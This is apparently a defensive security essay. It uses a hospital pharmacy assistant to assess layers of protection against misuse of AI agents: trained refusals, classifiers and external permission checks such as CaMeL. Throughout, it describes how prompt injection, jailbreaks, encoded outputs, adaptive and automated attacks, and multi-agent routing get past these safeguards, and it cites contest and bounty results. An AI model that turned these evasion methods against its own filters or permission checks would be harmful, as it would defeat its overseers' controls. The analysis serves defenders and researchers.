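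One of the simulated agents was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its system prompt included a rule never to look up anyone except the current user. The rule existed only as text, so if a participant persuaded the model to request another patient's record, no separate check would have blocked the request. The pharmacy would have the same weakness if it wrote "do not place orders" in the system prompt and left out the permission check.

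Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and achieved over 62,000 violations, a success rate of about 3.4%. The success rate per user session was 12.7%. Every model failed on every type of violation it faced. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, succeeded in 27.1%, even though models are supposed to give tool text the lowest priority. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

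Gray Swan then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them against 19 models as the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. One attack per task made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of tasks, depending on the model, and ten attacks per task made most models break them in nearly all tasks. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a library of proven prompts, and would be too high for one starting from nothing.

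Later models resist much better, though comparisons across contests are rough. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor contest with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 13 models. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success was harder because most attacks also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, but easier because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

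Anthropic had stopped reporting ART by the time of Opus 5 because its models were at or near the top score. It now uses attacks from a newer contest, and 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 5. No attacks succeeded in Anthropic's own browser tests, which covered 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Progress has not been steady. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7. Weak points also differ between models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if four of five judge models agreed. It found Opus 4.8 weakest on technical requests such as ransomware, where the two Fable models it tested almost never failed. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. If the cloud company replaces the pharmacy's model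 with a newer one, the hospital can no longer rely on its earlier test results to locate the weak points.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even a 0.2% success rate is unsafe if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula that gives a monitor's chance of catching a repeated attacker. With *p* at 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, which the pharmacy's scripter could send in a weekend, the probability is 63%. For small *p*, an attacker reaches an even chance after about 0.69/*p* attempts, or roughly 690 in this case. Training that cuts *p* to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That increase is measurable, but automation makes the extra attempts easy to send.

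The table compares the formula with published results. The ART figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
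| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10% after 200 | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer contest's attacks | 3.1% | 20% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, newer contest's attacks | 0.2% | 2% after 15 | 3% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over scenarios of unequal difficulty. Suppose that attacks succeed on 3% of attempts in one scenario out of ten and never succeed in the other nine. The average rate is then 0.3%. After 200 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in almost all of the weak scenarios and none of the others, or about 10% of the total. This invented split reproduces the second row, though Anthropic doesn't say how its scenarios actually differ. Repeated attempts help an attacker who has found a weak scenario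 but may not help against a strong one.

The independence assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises *p* over successive attempts, and a published method raises it for all attackers at once.

Testers can reduce the averaging problem by measuring each task separately. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) runs each task four times and calculates the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success. If one of the four runs succeeded, two runs picked at random include it half the time. Few buyers can see such figures. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026, and only Anthropic's showed how success rises with the number of attempts.

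### What this offers against each adversary

Trained refusals are most valuable against people who make little effort to get around them. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with 300 prohibited requests about elections, each in a single message, and it declined them all. In longer conversations that escalated gradually, it responded appropriately 91% of the time. The pharmacy's curious visitor would mostly get refusals and soon lose interest. A refusal is also enough for a relative who asks about another patient's prescriptions without realising that they are confidential. The model can recognise such a request even in wording that nobody at the hospital anticipated, which a fixed list of forbidden phrases can't do.

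How much a copied prompt would help the visitor depends on which model it has already beaten. Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model tested, 44% to 81% of the time depending on the model.

The number of attempts a skilled adversary needs depends heavily on the model and the date. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% got past the simple guardrail in the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final scenario, which had several layers of defence. A pharmacy that relied on a system prompt alone would be closer to the introductory task.

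Published rates are a poor guide to what the expert team could achieve, because they measure other people's attacks. Anthropic wrote that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses in Opus 4.5 would probably do better than its tests showed. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need defences outside the model that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from influencing its decisions.

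An administrator can delete a rule about doses from the system prompt in a minute, but this doesn't remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 strongly resisted plainly harmful system prompts. But if the administrator gives the assistant an ordering tool and asks it to order morphine for a hospital pharmacy, the request looks routine and contains nothing that would make the model refuse.

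## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

The classifiers that screen the pharmacy model's requests and answers return only scores, so a visitor can't argue with them as she can with the model, though she can still lower a score by changing her wording. The hospital can count a classifier's errors more easily than a model's refusals, because it can run the same ten thousand questions through the classifier and compare the mistakes at each threshold.

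### From text to a score

Developers usually make a classifier by fine-tuning a language model on texts labelled harmful or harmless. Most chat products display text as the model writes it, so an output classifier has to work while the answer is appearing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that computes a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. Text already on the screen stays there. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the software stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of cases.

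A classifier can also work from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a number *z*, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns into a probability of harm. The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. Only the company that runs the model can install a probe, so a customer such as a pharmacy would have to rely on its provider for one.

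### Moving the threshold

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 100,000 requests in a month, 100 of them attacks, and staff later label every request by hand. The invented figures below show what the input classifier would have done at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Attacks missed (of 100) | Honest users blocked (of 99,900) | Share of blocked requests that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
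| 0.7 (current setting) | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 8,000 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 stops 12 more attacks and blocks 900 more honest users, or 75 for each attack stopped. Lowering it further to 0.3 blocks 1,400 more honest users for each additional attack stopped. The change to 0.5 is therefore worthwhile only if stopping one attack matters more than serving 75 people with ordinary questions. That judgement may differ between a leaked patient record and a recipe for a controlled drug, which is a good reason to give each blocked category its own threshold.

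Because honest users far outnumber attackers, a classifier with a tiny error rate can still block more honest users than attackers. At a threshold of 0.7, it blocks only 0.1% of honest users, yet they make up more than half of everyone it blocks.

Anthropic chose its thresholds in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

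The error rate also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. A pharmacy's users ask about drugs all day, so a false-refusal rate measured on general traffic would probably understate theirs. The hospital needs to measure the rate on its own users' questions.

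The table's figures for missed attacks are less reliable than its figures for blocked honest users, because an attacker who gets blocked can try different wording, while honest users will ask much the same questions next month.

### A policy trained into the weights

Sharma and colleagues started from what they call a constitution, a list in ordinary language of permitted kinds of content, such as "listing common medications", and restricted kinds, such as "purifying restricted chemicals". A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for every category. The team then used software to generate more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known styles of jailbreak, and trained the classifiers on the result. Including the permitted categories improved robustness by more than 40%, since they helped the classifiers separate dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry.

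After training, the classifier runs without the text of the constitution, so a change to the policy takes effect only when the developer generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

Anthropic tested an early version of the defence by inviting 405 people to a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the defence was built and paid up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if an automatic grader scored it at least half as high as answers from a model without safeguards. The team estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

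None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. When full detail was required, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a programming error in the surrounding system let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

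The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the cut-off. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half detail, which might count as universal under a looser definition. Anthropic reasons that an attacker without expertise needs nearly every answer, because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with full help and half the time with partial help. They assume the guarded system gives full help 60% of the time and partial help 40% of the time, so the average success rate per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over fifty steps, the chance of completing the process falls from about 8% with full help throughout to about two in a million with the guarded system. The drop is this large only because the attacker gets one try at each step in the model.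 Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker who noticed a failure could ask again.

The early version was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A later version, aimed only at chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points of refusals and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. Human testers spent their thousands of hours attacking the early version, though those hours are often quoted alongside the later version's figures.

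### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's further testing found attacks that got past the separate input and output classifiers. Some produced answers that looked harmless unless one also read the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. To reduce that, they added a first classifier that uses less compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to the second. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, and the system averages the two scores when both classifiers have run. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

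The table gives the results for all four designs. A high-risk break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | High-risk breaks found | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
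| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new design saves a lot of computation, and the saving is easy to verify. If the older design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. The new design reduces false refusals by less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic.

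The evidence for greater robustness is only suggestive. If the final system had been as weak as the oldest one, testers would have found an average of 3.7 breaks in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also uneven because the designs protected different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions between tests. Some changes should have helped the attackers, such as a higher top payment of $35,000 and access to sample questions with the grader's criteria.

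Participants in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. They found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to develop and did not get answers to all eight questions at half detail. Testers had also failed to find an attack that got full detail on every question from the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

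In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack develops universal jailbreaks, and the only feedback it needs is whether the system blocked each input. AISI says over 3,700 hours of earlier human testing had produced one fully successful attack. The final 2026 system has a different testing record, so AISI may have attacked an earlier version. The result still matters for every version because automation can replace weeks of an expert's work with computing time.

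### A policy read at each request

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes open-weight models, in two sizes, trained to reason from whatever policy the operator provides and to label content under it. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows how one software package uses them. The package supplies the written policy as the system message, and the model reasons about the text and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

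The chief pharmacist could add a blocked category to such a classifier by writing a paragraph in its policy, and the change would apply to the next question. If a colleague complained of a wrong refusal, she could read the model's reasoning. With a two-word verdict, she would have no threshold to adjust, so she would have to reword the policy to make the classifier more or less strict. Anyone else who can edit the policy can also change what the classifier blocks.

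This flexibility makes screening slower and less accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach when a subject is too subtle for small classifiers, when developers have too few examples to train on, or when an explanation for each label matters more than speed. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. It also reports OpenAI's warning that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

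Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also found that their trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, wrongly refused fewer users and cost less to run than a larger model given written instructions on what to flag. That comparison predates gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to apply policies, so the gap may now be narrower. For the pharmacy, a trained classifier suits dangers that stay the same for years, such as the synthesis of controlled drugs, while a model that reads a written policy suits local rules that change every few months.

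### Why fixed tests gave false confidence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two defences that relied on the wording of the prompt had let through as little as 1% of the attacks in a standard benchmark, but they let through over 95% of the adapted ones.

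Four of the twelve defences were classifiers that screen text for planted instructions. Three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Most of the four were far smaller than the models Anthropic uses, and Constitutional Classifiers were not among the twelve, so these percentages don't apply to every classifier. They do show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test can be weak evidence of security.

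Nasr and colleagues did not limit the computing power of their automated attacks, and the attacks on classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A visitor to the pharmacy's website would see only whether her question had gone through. It makes sense to keep scores from users, especially now that some services return them to the customer's own software. But in a contest with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every case tested, even with limited feedback. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively beat all of them, while an automated search beat 69%.

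The fixed tests were misleading because nobody had adapted the attacks to the new defences, and developers had trained some of the defences on similar examples. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can at best fail to break it. How much we can learn from such a failure depends on who attacked the defence, what they knew and how long they spent.

By that standard, Anthropic's bounty programmes are much better evidence than its 95% result. The participants knew the design, could win money and could change tactics after each refusal. The 95% result comes from a fixed set of prompts, although some used techniques absent from the training data.

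Nasr and colleagues also warn against relying on models to grade the results, since graders can be fooled like any other classifier. In Sharma and colleagues' earlier study, the most successful participants mostly exploited the automatic grader, for instance with very long answers that earned points without giving much real help. Such errors make a defence look weaker than it is, while a grader that misses disguised harmful answers would make it look stronger.

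### Guarantees that can be proved

Some researchers have tried to avoid the cycle of attack and repair by proving that certain kinds of attack cannot succeed. The proofs are sound, but they cover only small classes of changes to a prompt.

Erase-and-check, the method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), protects against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on many shortened copies of it, each with some tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request *P*, and an attacker adds up to *d* tokens to disguise it. One of the shortened copies is then *P* itself, which the filter flags, so erase-and-check blocks the prompt whichever tokens the attacker added.

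It assumes that the filter recognises *P* in its plain form and that the attacker only adds tokens, at most *d* of them. The method has three versions, for additions at the end of the prompt, in one block anywhere, or scattered throughout. For a 30-token prompt and *d* = 20, checking for additions at the end takes 21 runs of the filter, and checking for a single block anywhere takes about 400. Checking for scattered additions takes over 4,500 runs even when *d* = 3. Each run is also another chance to flag an innocent prompt. The paper names running time as the main limitation and reports lower accuracy on safe prompts as *d* grows.

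*SmoothLLM* (2023) makes a different bet, that adversarial text is fragile. It makes *N* copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each at random, runs all of them through the model and goes with the majority. The proof assumes that the attack is "*k*-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change. Let α be the chance that a random copy changes that many. The probability that the defence holds is then the chance that at least half of the copies break the attack:

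Σ C(*N*, *t*) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over *t* from ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*.

If each of ten copies has an 80% chance of breaking the attack (α = 0.8), a majority vote stops the attack 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it does so only 37% of the time, because a majority vote helps only when most copies break the attack.

But *k*-instability is a property of the attack, which the attacker chooses. A string of odd characters found by a search program may stop working after a few typing errors, but a persuasive request in plain English will probably survive them. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested two kinds of attack against such changes and found that success declines gradually, without a sudden drop to zero. It proposes a weaker assumption, that an attack with at least *k* changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.3 in the example above, the guaranteed minimum chance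 that a copy breaks the attack is only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the guarantee falls from 99.4% to 76%.

The certificates would protect the pharmacy from someone who pastes a known string of odd characters after a forbidden question, but not from someone who rephrases the question, translates it or claims to be a doctor. Erasing words from a rephrased request does not recover the original, and adding a few spelling mistakes does not make a false claim less convincing.

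### Why no filter can be complete

Two theoretical papers argue that better classifiers will not close the gaps. One of them, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes filtering by form, such as allowing only listed sentences, from filtering by meaning, and its argument concerns the second. It assumes that the model follows instructions well enough to write its answer in any form the user asks for, and that the filter can't reverse the change. Any harmful answer then has a harmless-looking version that the user can convert back, so the filter can't determine from the text alone what the user will learn. The paper also shows that filtering by meaning can be undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. This is a known limit on predicting what a program will do from its text, and it applies here because models can write programs.

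Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no disguise. A user can ask for several pieces of information, each permissible, and combine them into something the policy forbids. A filter that judges each answer separately has nothing to block, however capable it is. They conclude that developers should treat this as a security problem and borrow methods from computer security.

A filter can respond to disguise by blocking whatever it can't read. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers did this by flagging any conversation that taught the model a code. The rule also blocks harmless puzzles, and it fails when the disguised answer reads like ordinary prose. Disguise also tends to make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA, its score fell from 74% to 32% under one attack that disguised its output and to 49% under another. The impossibility argument leaves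 out this loss, which matters to an attacker who needs accurate instructions. The wide difference between the two attacks suggests that someone may find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, conclude that external filters can't make a model safe on their own. They assume that the filter is separate from the model and has much less computation available, as most filters do to keep costs down. They also rely on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems take a long time to solve. Under these assumptions, an attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it must either block both or let both through. They find a similar barrier for filters on outputs.

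This result shows that no efficient filter works for some models, but it doesn't establish how easily anyone could attack the models now on sale. It also depends on the filter having less computing power than the model. A filter as strong as the model could solve the same puzzle and read the request, though it might need as much computing power to run as the model does. Even that filter could not stop a user from combining permissible answers unless it kept track of them, and it could still make ordinary classification mistakes.

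The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe does have access, because it reads the activations that the model computes while producing its answer. If the model has to understand a hidden request in order to answer it, those activations may contain some trace of that understanding. Nobody has proved that a probe would find this trace, but the proof doesn't rule it out, and a probe takes far less compute than a second model of equal strength.

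### What the measured cost means for each adversary

Since the proofs cover so little, the useful guarantee of a classifier is a measurement of how long it takes to break. Testers of Anthropic's final 2026 system spent 1,736 hours in total for one high-risk break, and that total is the better guide to what an average attacker should expect. A talented or lucky attacker might need only about 30 hours, the time the successful tester spent. Both figures apply only to questions about weapons of mass destruction. The pharmacy can't assume that a classifier for self-harm or patients' records, with less training and testing behind it, would be equally hard to break.

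The curious visitor gives up long before 30 hours. Classifiers also stop many prompts that trained refusals miss. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model with trained refusals, 2% after they added an input classifier, and 0.5% after they also added an output classifier. A visitor with a copied prompt is likely to fail unless someone has recently broken the same system and published the method. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

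The scripter, working alone, probably can't break the strongest classifiers in a free weekend. Having to open a new account whenever the provider notices his blocked requests would slow him further. He may well succeed against a small, widely available filter, particularly if he can run a copy at home and see its scores.

For the funded team, the classifier adds delay and expense. Outside experts broke one of Anthropic's designs, and AISI's attack shows that a team can automate much of the work. The hospital should assume that such a team will eventually get a forbidden answer, so it should not rely on a classifier alone to prevent an order for controlled drugs.

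The measured hours don't apply to the administrator, who can raise the thresholds. He can't do this if the model's developer runs the classifier on its own servers and keeps the thresholds out of the hospital's rule profile. That classifier would still block a question about nerve agents, but it would let through a routine-looking order for morphine, as the model's trained refusals would.

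## Permission checks enforced outside the model

A routine-looking order for morphine can get past the trained refusals and the classifiers, but not past the pharmacy's permission check, which depends only on which tool the model tries to use, regardless of the order's wording.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 James Anderson, in a planning study on computer security for the US Air Force, described a mechanism called a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource and decides whether the program has permission. Anderson assumed that some of the programs sharing a computer might be hostile, so he set three conditions:

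- Programs must be unable to alter the monitor, or a hostile one would grant itself permission.
- The monitor must check every access, or a hostile program would use whatever path avoids it.
- The monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody could be sure that it meets the other two conditions.

In an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program and the permission check takes the place of the monitor. The model only proposes an action, and separate code decides whether to carry it out. Developers can test this code without tricking a model. *Bounded Agents* (2026), for example, assumes that the model is already compromised, inserts the harmful tool call directly and records whether the surrounding system stops it. This measures the check alone, whereas an ordinary jailbreak contest also measures the model's refusals.

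A list of permitted tools is enough for the public assistant, which only needs to look up stock. It is not enough for an assistant that reads email and sends messages, because that assistant could forward a patient's record to a stranger using only permitted tools. The permission check must also depend on what the assistant is sending and where the recipient's address came from.

### How CaMeL works

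CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) makes this kind of check. It builds on a two-model design by the programmer Simon Willison. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and that CaMeL was an exception.

Suppose the hospital adds a second assistant for its staff, with access to email and messages. The chief pharmacist asks it to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to her colleague Maria. A privileged model reads her request, but not the email, and writes a short program:

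```
email = latest_email("supplier")
date = quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", email)
send_message("Maria", date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. On the second line, it gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The email may contain an attacker's hidden instruction to send out the patient list. That instruction can affect the value the model returns, but the program has no step that sends the list, so at worst Maria receives a wrong date.

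The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these records sources and readers. A value calculated from other values inherits their records. Before each tool call, a developer-written policy receives the tool's name, the values and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny". According to TechSpot, CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm a doubtful action.

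The records matter if the pharmacist asks the assistant to send the date to the address given in the email. Whoever wrote the email then chooses the recipient, even though the program does exactly what the pharmacist asked. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would deny the call.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that only the planner determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the values passed to those calls or used in the conditions. Separating the two models provides control-flow integrity, but data-flow security depends on the policies.

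CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is honest. This suits the staff assistant, where the danger is in the supplier's email. On the public website, the visitor may be the attacker, and CaMeL would still turn her request into a plan, so the hospital has to rely on the permitted list there.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks that use simulated office, chat, banking and travel tools, and 35 attacker goals that testers plant in the text the tools return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks at "comparable task performance". Other teams later reran the tests and confirmed the security, but found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) each compare CaMeL with a system of their own, and Nikolaou and colleagues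 tested CaMeL without attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the banking tasks three times with each of two models.

| Rerun of CaMeL | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| *Kairos* | 40.4% (87.0% with no defence) | 0.4% (28.3% with no defence) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 49 of 97 (51%) | not tested |
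| Garby and colleagues, banking only | 18 of 48 (37.5%) with each model | 0 of 588 completed runs |

The teams used different models and adaptations, which probably explains much of the spread in their results. CaMeL completed about half of the tasks or fewer in all four reruns.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than the design. If attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, 629 independent attempts would all fail about 4% of the time. Many of the attacks were also easy to stop. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that would not appear in any sensible plan for the user's task. Planning before reading untrusted text generally defeats these attacks without any policy. The exception was a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planner sometimes wrote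 a program that could call any tool the file named, which let whoever wrote the file control the agent.

The policies account for much of the lost usefulness. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 banking runs with one model and 34 with the other. With them on, it completed 18 with each. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 48 uncompleted tasks failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted, and CaMeL blocked most of the rest even though nobody was attacking. Some of these refusals are unavoidable. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the payment details come from an untrusted source, and the check cannot tell a genuine bill from a forged one.

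Stronger models lose less performance when they have to plan without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planning may not prevent refusals, since even a strong model cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

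CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

Planning ahead is harder still when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the plan has to cover pop-ups, failed clicks and pages the planner has never seen. Plans in the version by Foerster and colleagues averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. That version kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

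### Later improvements

Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. Their software, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a diagram of every sequence its steps could follow, and a program called a model checker searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the path and the planner tries again. If the hospital allowed orders, it could require a pharmacist's approval before every order on every path. In a test of such rules, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the test deliberately used rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT could check 22 of the 28 policies in CaMeL's own evaluation in advance. The others depend on facts known only at the time of the action, such as who can currently read a shared file.

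Garby and colleagues worked on Anderson's third condition. They found places where CaMeL's interpreter loses track of a value's origin, and a retry loop outside the tracked code that could leak a secret piece by piece. They built an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that it tracks values correctly. Their agent's planner may also approve specific uses of untrusted data before hidden instructions can reach the planner. The agent completed between 31 and 36 of the 48 banking runs, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Each approval is an exception to the guarantee, and both successful attacks used one.

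*Kairos* gives up more certainty for usefulness. It uses a second model as an oracle, and reports 84.6% of tasks completed and 1.3% of attacks successful. That may be a good trade-off for low-risk work. For orders of controlled drugs, however, security again depends on a model's judgement, which an expert team could try to fool.

### Covering every route to an action

A check on one tool is of little use if the agent can get the same result another way, which can include passing work to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. An attacker planted a command in a database, and a coordinating agent put text containing it into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in those instructions as a trusted request and sent private data to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its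 own rules. The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents loses control-flow integrity if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

The remedy is to pass instructions and data separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repaired version. The repair lowered the task success rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

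*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that can reach the same record through several interfaces. In one example, an agent has permission to grant someone read access to one repository. A check guards the graphical dialog, but an equivalent typed command reaches the same stored data without going through the check.

Zhu and Wang's method starts from the places where an action takes permanent effect and works backwards to every entry point. The reference system has twelve kinds of action and five interfaces (graphical, command line, programming interface, script and tool server), giving 60 registered routes. Software represents these routes as a graph, then removes the permission check from the graph. If any entry point can still reach a permanent effect, the check can be bypassed, and the software rejects the configuration. Zhu and Wang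 added a bypass to five of the routes, and the software rejected all five configurations.

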